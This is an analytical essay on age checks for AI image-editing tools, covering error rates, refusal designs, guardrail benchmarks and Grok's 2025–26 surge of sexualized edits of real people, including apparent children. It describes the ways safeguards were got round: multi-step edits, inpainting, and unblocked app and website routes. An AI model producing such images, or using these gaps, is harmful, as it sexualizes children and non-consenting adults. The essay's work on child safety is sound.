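The check misses 300 photos of children and refuses 4,750 of adults. Of its 9,450 flags, 4,700 are correct, which is just under half. The false refusal rate is low, but it applies to 19 times as many adults as there are children. The share of correct flags would fall to 16% if only 1% of the uploads showed minors, and rise to 82% if 20% did.

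Most people who upload a photo of a child presumably want to brighten it or remove a stranger from the background, so not all of the 300 misses would lead to abusive images. How many do harm depends on what users ask for, which the error rates don't measure.

The same effect appears in real tests. The most sensitive detector that Creţu and colleagues tried was right about only 35% of the pictures it flagged as showing children. About 17% of the pictures in the test set showed children.

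OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reports test results for a classifier the company built to screen uploaded photos in a working product. The classifier labels each upload as showing a photorealistic child, a photorealistic adult or no photorealistic person, and uses "child" if both a child and an adult are present. OpenAI tuned it to label borderline cases as children. On a test set of nearly 4,000 images, it found 97% of the children, and 80% of its "child" labels were correct. It labelled only 77.6% of the adults as adults. Since it rarely labelled a photo of a person as showing no one, it must have labelled about a fifth of the adults as children.

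Children made up more than a quarter of that test set. If they made up 5% of uploads, the rest were adults, and the error rates stayed the same, only about one "child" label in five would be correct. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes a newer system in which a reasoning model examines the photo and the request together, but it gives no separate error rates for recognizing minors, so outsiders can't tell whether the balance between children missed and adults refused has changed.

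### Why a flag can justify a refusal but not a report

A flag that is right half the time can still be a good reason to refuse an edit, because a wrongly flagged adult loses one picture and nobody is accused. A report to the authorities, however, names a person and may start a criminal investigation. If the company in the example reported every flag, more than half of its reports would concern photos of adults.

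Even a correct flag would be poor grounds for a report, because it shows only that somebody uploaded a photo of a child, which parents do all the time. A request to undress the person in the photo is much stronger evidence of wrongdoing, but the company would still be relying on the age judgment to conclude that the person is a child. So it makes sense for a trained person to review the photo and the request before the company reports anyone on this basis.

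Companies already treat the two kinds of evidence differently. When an upload is confirmed to match a known abuse image, OpenAI rejects it, bans the account and reports the case to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American organization that receives such reports. When GPT-4o image generation launched, a "child" label from the age classifier meant only that the system refused to edit the photo. Runway's *Our Approach to Child Safety* makes a similar distinction for the company's AI video tools. Runway permanently bans any user who violates its rule against sexualizing children, and reports violations "where appropriate".

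### Several photos of the same child

The miss rate is for a single photo, but a user who wants to undress a particular classmate may have dozens of pictures of her from social media and needs only one to pass the screen.

Creţu and colleagues analyse how many attempts a user needs to get a forbidden picture from an image generator. If each attempt succeeds with probability r and the attempts are independent, they give the chance of at least one success in n attempts as 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. With a miss rate of 6%, as in the example above, the chance that at least one photo passes is 46% for ten photos (1 − 0.94¹⁰) and 71% for 20.

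Age estimates for photos of the same person are not independent, however. NIST tests algorithms on self-portraits that the artist Noah Kalina has taken nearly every day since 2000. He holds the camera the same way each time, but his hair, the lighting and the background vary, which can change the estimate. If the shape of his face makes software overestimate his age, it will tend to do so in every photo.

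Part of the error comes from the photo and part from the person. If all of it came from the person, 6% of children would pass as adults in every photo and the rest never would, so the risk would be the same for ten photos as for one. The real miss rate over ten photos must lie between that 6% and the 46% expected if errors were independent from photo to photo. Suppose that a fifth of children look old for their age and pass in 30% of their photos, while the others never pass. The miss rate per photo is still 6%, but over ten photos it rises to 19%. All of that risk falls on the children who look older, 97% of whom would have at least one of their ten photos pass.

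This is a strong reason to count attempts per account. If the tool stops accepting edits from a user after three refusals, the worst case in the example falls from 46% to 17%. The count should include only refused requests to undress or sexualize someone, because a parent editing a holiday album will also upload many photos of one child. The company only has to save a number for each account. It doesn't need to recognize the child or keep the pictures, since age estimation works without storing a photo or a facial template.

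For biological risks, OpenAI already looks for ongoing patterns of misuse and sometimes suspends the account. A limit on refused edits would be simpler to run, but its effectiveness depends on how well the company controls who can open a new account. An adult who looks 16 may also set off the check with every photo of herself. Three refusals are therefore a reason to pause the account and have a person review it, but they shouldn't count as three separate pieces of evidence that the user is targeting a child.

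### The argument over a high cut-off

The case for a high cut-off is that missing a child does much more harm than refusing an adult. A miss can produce a sexual image of a real child, which nobody can reliably recall once it has spread, while a false refusal leaves an adult without an edit. Gaul and colleagues argue similarly that when police software mistakes a child for an adult, a case of abuse goes undetected, but when it mistakes an adult for a child, an officer only has to look at the picture and discard it. The comparison is imperfect because an editing tool usually has no officer to correct the mistake, but the harm to a refused adult is still small next to the harm to a child.

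A company can make this weighing explicit if its software gives a probability p that the person is a minor. Refusing is the better choice when

p × cost of a miss > (1 − p) × cost of a false refusal

If the company considers one miss as bad as 99 false refusals, it should refuse whenever p is above 1%. This rule would refuse the person in the earlier example, whom the software rates as equally likely to be 16 or 20, whereas a cut-off of 18 would let them pass. Setting a high cut-off age is a less precise way to get the same caution.

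Even a high cut-off leaves some children unprotected. In NIST's update of 15 May 2026, the lowest miss rate at a cut-off of 25 was 1.7%, plus or minus 1.0 percentage points, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. A high cut-off also doesn't protect all children equally. When Hanaoka and colleagues raised the cut-off from 25 to 28, Yoti-001's miss rate for 14- to 17-year-olds fell to 3.2% for girls and 0.3% for boys, so it still missed girls about ten times as often as boys.

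The main objection is that the check wrongly refuses the same adults again and again. A 21-year-old may never get past a check that a 45-year-old will hardly ever notice. Some adults will have this problem for much longer. *Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome* (2025) found that age software tends to put adults with Down syndrome in children's age ranges. In one of its tests, which used 51 images of people with the condition in their twenties, the software placed 15 images in the 10-to-19 range. The sample is small, and that range includes ages 18 and 19. Still, being classed as a child is an indignity for an adult, and a higher cut-off would make it more common.

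Other systems resolve the conflict in the adult's favour. *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems* describes software that flags a registration only if the estimated age crosses the threshold by more than a set margin. One margin in the study is a tenth of the threshold, or 1.8 years at 18, so someone who registers as 19 would be flagged only if the software estimated their age at below 16.2. The flag goes to an operator, and the declared age remains the main evidence. That is reasonable when there is a declared age and somebody to check it. An editing tool normally has neither for the person in the photo, so its margin should be above 18.

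The better reply to the objection is that the harm from a false refusal depends on which edit the tool refuses. OpenAI's 2025 policy barred all edits to photos of realistic children, so an adult whom the classifier took for a child couldn't even change the background. If the tool applies the high cut-off only to edits that undress or sexualize, the same adult loses very little, and mostly edits that many tools shouldn't offer for photos of real people anyway. The objection still holds for edits in between. A shop that wants to show swimwear on its 20-year-old models has a legitimate purpose, but a tool using Ondato-001 with a cut-off of 25 would refuse about three quarters of them.

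## Combining the age judgment with the edit that is requested

To decide whether to refuse an edit, a tool has to consider both whether the uploaded photo shows a child and what edit is requested. Detecting a child isn't enough to justify a refusal, because parents have good reasons to edit pictures of their children, and the request alone isn't enough to decide either.

### A decision table

The table below combines the person's apparent age with the requested edit. The person counts as clearly an adult if the age estimate reaches a cut-off, such as 25, and as clearly a child if the estimate is so low that the software would rarely give it to an adult. Everyone else counts as uncertain, including people whose age the software can't estimate because the photo shows no usable face.

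| Requested edit | Clearly a child | Uncertain | Clearly an adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| New background | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Ordinary clothes | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Swimwear | Refuse | Refuse | Depends on the design |
| Underwear | Refuse, send to a reviewer | Refuse, count against the account | Depends on the design |
| Nudity | Refuse, send to a reviewer | Refuse, count against the account | Depends on the design |

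An output check follows every edit that the table allows. The lower rows of the last column have no fixed answer because companies disagree about whether to offer sexualizing edits of adults.

Age matters only in those lower rows, so a 22-year-old whom the software mistakes for 17 can still change the background or try on a winter coat. Uncertain cases get the same refusals as clear ones, but the consequences for the user are milder, because a borderline age estimate is weak evidence that the user targeted a child.

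### Four changes of clothes

Adding a school uniform to a photo of a child is a very ordinary clothing edit. The same request needs more care when the photo shows an adult, because a uniform can make the person look younger, and if the user also asks for a sexual pose, the result may appear to show a minor. A text filter that treats "school uniform" as a warning sign would refuse a parent editing their child's photo, and one that ignores the phrase would miss the sexualized edit of the adult. The table allows the uniform for everyone and relies on the output check to detect a sexual result.

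A costume request is harder to judge in advance, because the word "costume" covers everything from a dinosaur suit to a very revealing outfit. Many such requests are harmless. In *Content policy clarification*, a post on Google's developer forum, a developer who plans to sell superhero portraits of children describes trying 24 edits on photos of their own children. Google's Gemini image model completed all of them. The test was small and produced drawings rather than realistic pictures, but a good check should let requests like these through.

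The image model can also interpret an ambiguous request harmlessly, here by choosing an outfit that covers the child. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a "thinking" mode that the company trained to turn forbidden requests into acceptable pictures. On prompts written to provoke violations, 6.7% of the images generated in this mode broke the company's rules before any filtering, compared with 22.0% in the standard mode.

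Whether adding a swimsuit undresses a child depends on what the child was wearing before. A parent may want to change the colour of the swimsuit a child already has on in a beach photo, which exposes nothing new, whereas replacing a school jumper with a swimsuit undresses the child. Under the rules in the table, the tool refuses both edits, because telling them apart by comparing how much of the body shows before and after would add a second uncertain measurement to save parents a small inconvenience.

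An undressing request is the easiest of the four because its wording makes the purpose plain. When the photo clearly shows a child, the service may do more than refuse. According to OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025), the company bans anyone who attempts to generate CSAM and reports them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. OpenAI also says its human experts review content only after a classifier has flagged possible abuse.

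### Applying a written policy

A company could write the decision table in words and give it to a vision-language model along with each photo and request. This would make the rules easy to change, but recent tests suggest that many models don't follow such rules reliably.

*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested image guardrails, models that decide whether a picture breaks a set of rules. Three vision-language models first recorded facts about each picture, such as whether someone is wearing swimwear, and a majority vote settled disagreements. A short program then applied a policy to those facts. For example, a policy for a family-friendly site blocks a picture of a bikini, but one for an online lingerie shop allows it. Of the 265 pictures in the test, 262 had different correct answers under different policies.

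The researchers tested whether guardrails applied the policy by pairing cases that had the same picture but opposite correct answers. A guardrail got credit only if it answered both correctly. GPT-5.4 scored 45.5 out of 100, Gemini 3 Flash Preview scored 50.6, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 18.8. Llama Guard 4, which was built for moderation, scored 1.6. Many of these models could recognize risky content but gave the same answer regardless of the policy. The researchers' own model, trained on such pairs, scored 72.1 and took about 0.16 seconds per decision.

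The rule on children hardly varies between policies, so a guardrail that doesn't use the policy text may still apply it correctly. Song and colleagues wrote seven policies on nudity, and all block pictures that sexualize minors, although the medical-reference policy exempts medical or educational images. The greater danger for an editing tool is in the swimwear and underwear rows, where the correct answer can change with the person's age. The benchmark doesn't test those rows directly, because its guardrails classify finished pictures and don't receive edit requests.

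The researchers' method for producing their correct answers may be more useful to an editing tool than the guardrails they tested. A model can report the apparent age and the kind of edit, and ordinary code can then look up the answer in the table. If the tool makes a mistake, the company can see whether the model misjudged the photo or the rule was wrong. An editing tool would need to change how Song and colleagues' system handles a fact that the models can't settle, which it counts as absent. That never happened in their data, but in an editing tool it would mean treating a person as an adult whenever the models couldn't tell whether the photo showed a child.

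### Refusing everyone or only apparent minors

A company can choose between two designs for the undecided column of the table. The tool can reject sexualizing edits of every real person (a universal refusal), or it can allow some of those edits if the person appears to be an adult (an adult exception).

The difference between refusing all sexualizing edits and allowing them for adults matters most when the age check is wrong. A tool might fail to recognize 2% of sexualizing edits and mistake 6% of children for adults. If it refuses every sexualizing edit it recognizes, 2% of attempts to sexualize a child's photo get through. If it makes an exception for adults, 6% of the remaining 98% also get through because the tool takes those children for adults, which brings the total to 7.9%.

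A universal refusal also relies on an easier judgment, because the tool has to recognize that the photo shows a real person but doesn't have to judge that person's age. In OpenAI's test, its 2025 upload classifier detected 99% of the photorealistic people, slightly more than its detection rate for children. When it labelled a picture as showing a photorealistic person, it was right 90.5% of the time, so the tool would also refuse to edit some drawings.

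The universal refusal also protects adults. An editing tool usually can't verify that an adult in a photo has agreed to be shown undressed, and without that consent the result is nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII). Minnesota's law against nudification applies whatever the person's age, and X adopted a similar rule for Grok in January 2026, saying it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothing.

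The case for an adult exception begins with people who edit photos of themselves. An adult who wants a nude or sexualized picture of her own body harms nobody by making one, and a universal refusal treats her like someone targeting a stranger. Refusals also affect businesses. In *Possible regression in IMAGE_SAFETY filtering for Nano Banana Pro*, another post on Google's forum, someone who works in the lingerie and sleepwear industry complains that the company's image model had started rejecting ordinary product pictures. The writer had been using it to save money on photo shoots with human models. This is one customer's account and doesn't establish why the image model refused, but the use is legitimate and losing it costs the business money.

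An exception for adults needs more than an age estimate, because a person who looks 30 may not have consented to the edit. Some companies ask the user to confirm that the people in the photo have agreed. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) describes this requirement for its video app Sora, though the app blocked sexual material regardless. The declaration gives the company a clear rule to enforce, but a pupil who wants a nude image of a classmate can falsely confirm consent.

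A stronger version would compare the photo with a live selfie from the user and check the user's identity document, to show that the user is an adult and is the person in the photo. The service would then have to handle face data and identity documents. It would also still have to judge how old the person looks in the photo, because neither check shows when the photo was taken.

For a general-purpose editing tool, refusing these edits for everyone seems clearly better. Refusal inconveniences adults who want such pictures, but an exception for adults would make children's safety depend on software that can't reliably tell 17 from 18. The exception is easier to defend in a specialized service, such as one for clothing companies that hold contracts and proof of age for their models. Such a service can base its decision on documents about a known person and use the age estimate only to catch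 photos that don't match those documents.

A tool that refuses to make sexualizing edits of anyone still needs age estimation, because someone has to decide which edits count as sexualizing. If the company exempts swimwear so that shops can use the tool, the decision to allow a swimwear edit depends on age again. Knowing that a photo shows a child also lets the tool treat ambiguous requests more strictly, and it affects whether a reviewer needs to see the case.

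### Several people in one photo

If a photo shows a mother and her daughter, it may be unclear whom the user wants to edit. For sexualizing edits, the tool should apply the younger person's row of the decision table even when the user plainly means the mother, because undressing her would produce a sexual picture with a child in it. For a new coat or background, the answer is the same for both of them, so the tool usually doesn't need to identify the target. A tool that bans every edit of a child would have to do so before it could let the mother change her own jacket.

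In a face swap, each of the two photos may look acceptable alone. The portrait may show a clothed child, and the other picture an adult whose nudity the service permits. The request to "swap the faces" doesn't reveal the problem either. The tool has to judge the intended result using the lower of the two ages. Mai and colleagues cite a test in which researchers asked 155 face-swap services to put a face onto a nude image. About 70% complied, and safeguards blocked the request at the rest.

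### Adults who upload pictures of themselves as children

A 40-year-old might want to repair a scratched photo of herself at eight or add colour to it. The table allows these edits for any child's photo, so she does not have to identify herself. A tool that refuses all edits of children's photos would block them.

A sexualizing edit of the same photo is different, because the result would sexualize a child even though the person requesting it is now an adult. The tool also has no practical way to tell her from someone who found her childhood photo online. Basing the refusal on the age shown in the photo, rather than on the user's verified age, handles both cases correctly.

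An edit can also make an adult look like a child, for instance when a user asks to see what someone looked like at school. Checking only the uploaded photo would not catch this, so the tool also needs to judge the apparent age of the person in the result.

### Edits made in several steps

A user may reach a forbidden result through a series of edits that each look acceptable. Mai and colleagues note that nudification relies on operations that are individually harmless and common in legitimate software. They also cite research in which inpainting restored an image model's ability to depict nudity after its developers appeared to have removed it. Testing each function separately can therefore understate what a tool can produce.

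The decision table works for a series of edits only if the tool keeps track of the original upload. The tool should attach the age judgment to that upload and apply it to every later version, because each edit may change how old the person looks. It should also compare each new result with the original photo. If it compares only with the previous version, it can approve a series of small changes that it would have refused as a single edit.

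This gets harder when the user saves a picture and uploads it again as new. OpenAI's guide *Build with child safety in mind* advises companies that build products on its models to link every upload to a user and to send OpenAI the same coded identifier with each of that user's requests, which can reveal a pattern across sessions. OpenAI also adds an invisible watermark to pictures from its current image system. A tool could use a similar mark to recognize pictures it has already edited and treat them with extra caution, though OpenAI describes its watermark only as a way to show where an image came from.

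There is little public evidence on how well any of this works. Song and colleagues limited their benchmark to single pictures and say that a guardrail may need to track earlier turns in multi-turn conversations. OpenAI doesn't report separate results for multi-step edits in its current system.

### What an output check adds

The output check has to determine whether the edited picture is sexual and whether it shows a child. Sexual content is usually easier to judge than age. Song and colleagues found that nudity was among the simpler categories for many guardrails, because the evidence is visible in the picture.

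When the editor joins a child's face to an adult-looking body, the body can mislead a model that judges age from the whole picture. A program that estimates age from the face alone avoids this problem if the editor leaves the face unchanged, as inpainting usually does, but its estimate may shift if the editor redraws the face.

The tool can guard against this by remembering what it saw at upload. It should block a sexual result if

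the lower of the two age estimates, before and after the edit < cut-off age

Suppose the software estimates a girl's age at 15 in her school portrait and 27 in the edited picture. With a cut-off of 25, a check that looks only at the output would allow the edited picture, but this rule blocks it. The rule also blocks a sexual picture that edits a 30-year-old to look 14. A universal refusal is simpler still, since the tool blocks any sexual result made from a photo of a real person.

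Using the same age software on both the upload and the result adds less protection than two independent checks would, because the errors are related, as they are with several photos of the same child. If the software estimates a girl's age as 26 in the upload, it will probably give about the same age for the result. If each check misses 6% of children, the two together would miss only 0.36% if their errors were independent, but related errors make the combined miss rate higher. An output check helps most when it uses different evidence, such as the nudity in the result.

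OpenAI's figures for Images 2.0 show how much combining two different checks can help. The company counted how many of the generated pictures that its grading model flagged as breaking the rules would have been caught by a check on the written prompt, and how many by a check on the finished image.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures that broke the rules | 685 | 464 |
| Caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
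| Caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Caught by at least one | 96.1% | 87.5% |

Together, the two checks missed 3.9% of the pictures in standard mode and 12.5% in thinking mode. Independent errors would have produced rates of 2.9% and 12.0%, so the checks rarely failed on the same pictures for the same reason. The figures cover violence, hate and other categories as well as sexual content, and OpenAI doesn't say how many of the prompts involved children or uploaded photos.

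OpenAI's test of the newer Images 2.5 does give separate results for sexual content. The main version of the model let through 0.52% of the 193 adversarial prompts in that category (one picture), compared with 2.07% (four pictures) for Images 2.0. OpenAI says the difference is not statistically significant. These results also combine adults and minors.

More checks also mean more false refusals. When OpenAI tested GPT-4o's image generation on conversations written by people trying to defeat its safeguards, adding refusals by the chat model to the existing filters raised the share of safe outcomes from 95.5% to 97.1% but lowered the share of permitted requests that the system accepted from 94.1% to 85.6%. On text prompts meant to resemble ordinary use, the share accepted fell only from 99.6% to 99.3%. The added refusals therefore probably affect most users little, though people whose harmless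 requests resemble abusive ones will notice them.

### Safety by Design and what companies publish

Thorn, an American nonprofit that develops tools against child sexual abuse, and the organization All Tech Is Human published a set of principles called Safety by Design, which several AI companies have signed. Thorn's *Protect your AI model from misuse* turns the principles into a checklist for developing, deploying and maintaining a model. During development, companies should remove child sexual abuse material (CSAM) from their training data and keep pictures of children separate from adult sexual content. Once the model is in use, they should monitor prompts for attempts to obtain CSAM, scan uploads and outputs for it, and warn users whose prompts look suspicious. Later, they should remove older models and services that people use to nudify images of children.

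Separating the training data should make it harder for a model to combine childhood with sexual content. This protection is weaker in an editor, where the uploaded photo supplies the child's face and a model that has learned only adult nudity could still add an adult body. The checklist asks companies to scan uploads for CSAM but doesn't mention judging the age of people in ordinary photos, which would protect a child in a school portrait.

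Anthropic, which has signed the principles, avoids most of the problem in its own products because Claude doesn't produce photorealistic images or video. Its guidance makes outside developers responsible for safeguards in what they build with Claude, and describes no age check for ordinary uploads.

Google says less about children's photos in the material it publishes with its image models. Google DeepMind says its safety tests for Gemini 3 Pro Image include child safety. The model card for a later model, *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image*, refers to the company's general AI policies and to the safety information for the underlying language model.

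OpenAI has published the most detail, and its rules have changed several times. In March 2025, it barred all edits of photorealistic children but said it would consider whether it could safely allow them later. Users could still generate realistic pictures of children from text alone. A few months later, OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025) told users not to edit pictures of any real person without that person's explicit consent.

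OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* describes a stricter rule for video. At launch, the company restricted uploads showing any photorealistic person, regardless of age. By March 2026, Sora accepted photos of people if the user declared that those people had consented, with stricter limits for "kids and young-looking persons", which also covers adults who look like minors. OpenAI closed Sora the following month.

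OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force from 20 November 2026, prohibit sexualizing anyone under 18 and making intimate content without consent. Images 2.5 checks the photo and the request together, as the decision table requires. But the system cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 don't say how the software judges age, what cut-off it uses, or whether the 2025 ban on editing children's photos still applies. Outsiders therefore know that OpenAI means to refuse requests to undress a child, but not whether a parent may change the coat their child is wearing in a photo.

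Smaller companies that build editing tools on these models may assume the model's developer has already handled the problem. OpenAI offers them a separate moderation service that checks text and images for harmful content. The service's category for sexual content involving minors works only on text, so it can't connect a harmless request for a new outfit with the child in the photo.

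## Grok's image editing from December 2025

In late December 2025, users of the social network X flooded Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, with requests to undress people in photos, including children. Grok posted many of the results in public threads, so outside researchers could collect and count them. They know much less about the safeguards that should have prevented these images. The fullest account is the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), a report under the country's privacy law for businesses. Its description of the safeguards relies largely on what X and xAI told investigators.

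### Safeguards before the surge

People could reach Grok in three ways. Anyone on X could tag the @Grok account in a thread, and it would reply publicly there. X also had a built-in private Grok chat, and xAI ran a separate app and website. All three offered the same image model, but a restriction on one did not automatically apply to the others.

The @Grok account had been able to edit images since about April 2025, and by May journalists were reporting that people were using it to undress women in photos. In July, xAI switched to a new model, Grok Imagine, which was better at preserving the face in the original photo. On 23 and 24 December, X added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on the platform, including other people's, so someone who wanted to alter a classmate's portrait no longer had to save and upload it. On a platform like this, a check on the ages of people in input photos has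 to cover photos taken from posts as well as uploads.

xAI told the Commissioner that it already filtered inputs and outputs, moderated content and compared images with lists of known CSAM. The only detail it gave about the filters was that some classifiers looked for key words such as "child". None of this would recognize a child in an ordinary photo if the request didn't mention one. The Commissioner's list of safeguards ends with "amongst others", so xAI may have had an age check that it didn't describe. It would be odd, though, to leave one out when answering a regulator about exactly this kind of failure.

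The companies had also misjudged who would misuse the tool. X assessed the privacy risks of an older image model and didn't add Grok Imagine to the assessment until March 2026. xAI mentioned sexual exploitation in its own assessment but rated the occasional sexualized deepfake a low risk, given its safeguards. Another precaution was to limit how much people could do without logging in, so that xAI could identify and ban bad actors.

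A limit on refused edits per account might work against a few persistent abusers, but it does little when thousands of people each make one or two requests. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a study for the European nonprofit AI Forensics, collected 20,000 images that @Grok had posted. They came from about 8,500 users, an average of 2.4 images each. The collection was incomplete, so the true average is higher, but such a limit would probably have stopped only a minority of these users.

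### The surge and the response

X and xAI say they became aware of the problem on 28 December. The same day, @Grok posted an apology for an image of two girls, with "estimated ages 12-16", in sexualized clothing. On 31 December, Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini, and requests rose sharply. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times investigation, counted more than 4.4 million images from @Grok between 31 December and 8 January, up from 311,762 in the nine days before.

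On 2 January, a post from the @Grok account attributed images of minors in minimal clothing to "lapses in safeguards". Both this post and the apology came from an account that normally publishes the chatbot's replies to users, so they are weak evidence of what people at xAI had found out. The date of 28 December is more reliable because the companies gave it to the Commissioner.

The table lists the main changes that the companies reported to the Commissioner.

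| Date in 2026 | Change | What it limited |
|---|---|---|
| 8 January | Only paying X subscribers could get images from @Grok | Who could ask |
| 8 January | @Grok blocked sexualized deepfakes of identifiable people | Which edits |
| 14 January | The same block covered Grok's chat on X, the app and the website | Which edits |
| By June | The app and website stopped making images for non-paying users in the Imagine tab | Who could ask |
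| By June | xAI introduced safeguards to "better detect images of minors" | Possibly whose photo |

Most press reports, including one in The Independent, give 9 January as the date of the limit to paying users. The limit was a weak safeguard, since a paying adult can misuse a child's photo as easily as anyone else. Conger and colleagues note that it did cut the number of images substantially.

On 14 January, X announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing images of real people "in revealing clothing" (quoted in Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). This refusal is universal. xAI also said it would block users from generating images of people in revealing clothing "where it's illegal", according to NDTV's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX*. This second rule depends on the user's location, so it would not protect a child whose photo someone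 edits from a country with no such law.

The companies introduced their first technical measures more than ten days after 28 December. The Commissioner called this insufficient and untimely. Nearly all of the 4.4 million images appeared during that delay.

### Counting what Grok posted

Bouchaud's 20,000 images date from 25 December to 1 January. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small vision-language model from Google, classified each image by whether it showed a person, how old the person looked and whether they wore minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini. It classified 53% of the images as showing minimal attire and 2%, or about 400, as showing a person who appeared to be 18 or younger.

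That 2% includes fully clothed children and 18-year-old adults, so it is not a count of sexualized children. Bouchaud reviewed the subset by hand and found 30 images of young women or girls in minimal attire. Some of the children Grok depicted looked younger than five. Most of the other cases involved teenagers, and often a girl had posted a picture of herself with a harmless request to Grok before other users replied with sexual ones.

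The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, produced the most widely quoted estimates. Its researchers drew 20,000 posts at random from the 4,621,335 posts with images that @Grok made between 29 December and 8 January, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued*. They used AI-assisted classification and, as MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026) notes, covered only images that Grok had posted publicly. They classed 12,995 of the sampled images as sexualized, a figure given in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Of these, 101 appeared to show children. The group then scaled up:

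sexualized images: 12,995 ÷ 20,000 × 4,621,335 ≈ 3,002,700

sexualized images of children: 101 ÷ 20,000 × 4,621,335 ≈ 23,300

The first estimate's sampling error is small, about 30,000 either way. The second estimate is based on only 101 images, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000 even if every age label were correct.

CCDH defined "sexualized" broadly, including anyone in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The estimate is not a count of nonconsensual edits, because CCDH did not examine the prompts or the original photos. It therefore couldn't separate edits of real people from images generated from text alone, or tell whether a person was already in swimwear in the original or had asked for the edit.

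Conger and colleagues made a narrower estimate that covered only women. They ran two AI models on 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January, one to find women and the other to find sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million over nine days, were sexualized images of women. They gave no separate estimate for children.

The figure of 6,700 images an hour comes from Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher who analysed @Grok's posts over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) describes it as a count of images identified as "sexually suggestive or nudifying". CCDH's estimate works out at about 11,400 an hour and the New York Times estimate at about 8,300. I would not read much into the gaps between these hourly figures, since all three are in the thousands. Oh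 also put the sexualized share of Grok's images at 85%, according to TechSpot, well above CCDH's 65%, so the definitions or samples must have differed considerably.

### Apparent age in the counts

Bouchaud and CCDH based their figures for children on how old people in the pictures looked, because neither knew anyone's actual age. The figures therefore have the same weaknesses as the checks an editing tool would run.

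Bouchaud's 2% is the less reliable figure. Gemini put the median age of the women at 22.5, and 92% of them looked under 30, so many people in the sample were close to the cutoff of 18, where the software's mistakes matter most. If Gemini mistook 1% of the adults for minors, those mistakes would account for nearly half of the 400 images. Bouchaud's manual check could remove such mistakes from the final 30, but it covered only the images that Gemini had labelled as 18 or younger, so it would have missed any girls Gemini had mistaken for adults.

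CCDH counted people who were "clearly under the age of 18", according to The Independent's report as republished by Newswav. This standard reduces the risk of counting young-looking adults, but it probably leaves out many 16- and 17-year-olds. A small error rate would still change the count substantially, because about 12,900 of the sexualized images showed apparent adults. Mistaking 1% of such adults for children would add 129 images to the count of 101, and if 1% of the apparent adults were actually children, the true number would be more than double the count.

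All these judgments are also based on the edited pictures, in which an adult-looking body may have made some children look like adults. Checking the original photos might have identified more of them as children, but nobody has published a comparison of the original and edited pictures.

The counts are good evidence that Grok sexualized pictures of people who looked like children, and that this happened far too often to be accidental. They don't establish how many children were affected, and they are not counts of confirmed CSAM. Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that users generated at least 23,000 CSAM images, which treats an estimate based on apparent age and revealing clothing as a minimum number of illegal images.

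### Musk's denial

On 14 January, Musk said he knew of no "naked underage images" made by Grok, and added "Literally zero", Sherwood News reported. His statement covers only naked images that he knew of, whereas most of the images in the counts above showed people in bikinis or other revealing clothes. It could therefore be literally true even if all 101 of CCDH's images were as described.

More direct evidence about nakedness comes from Grok's app and website, which those counts didn't cover. The Internet Watch Foundation said people had used the app to generate sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13, according to Indicator. AI Forensics examined about 800 items recovered from Grok's website and app, and judged that almost 10% showed photorealistic, very young-looking people in sexual activity. "Very young" is again a judgment of appearance, and the items were not a random sample, so the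 10% doesn't apply to everything Grok made. Both findings were public before Musk posted his denial.

The Canadian regulator also looked beyond nudity and investigated sexualized deepfakes in general. The Commissioner declined to estimate their number but concluded that Grok's output had included both CSAM and NCII, partly because the companies didn't deny it. X said it had removed 126 posts of these two kinds by 6 March after reports from Canadian users. The count covers only what those users noticed and reported, and X didn't say how many of the posts showed children and how many showed adults.

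### What still worked after the limits

The limit to paying users closed one route, but people without subscriptions could still edit images and digitally undress people, according to The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026). They could use the edit button, which led to Grok's website, or go to the website or app directly.

The block on sexualized edits had a larger effect on what @Grok posted. AI Forensics' follow-up study, *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), found that the share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10% by 13 and 14 January. X announced its block only on the 14th, so most of the fall presumably came from an earlier block that xAI says it applied to @Grok on the 8th. Charging for images would reduce their number, but there is no obvious reason it would change the share in minimal attire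 so much.

Conger and colleagues found that by 22 January, Grok on X was largely ignoring requests to put women in bikinis but had still made images of them in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. Those are less revealing than bikinis on an adult, but putting a fully dressed child in a swimsuit is an undressing edit. The article describes only images of women, so it is unclear how Grok handled photos of girls.

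The app and website remained the larger gap. xAI told the Canadian investigators it had extended the block to both on 14 January, for all users. Yet Conger and colleagues reported eight days later that people could still generate sexual content there in private, and AI Forensics found that the results could include full nudity. As of 19 January, the nonprofit was still finding Grok Imagine images and videos of suspected minors, which it passed to French regulators. xAI may have installed the block, but these findings are hard to reconcile with one that worked reliably.

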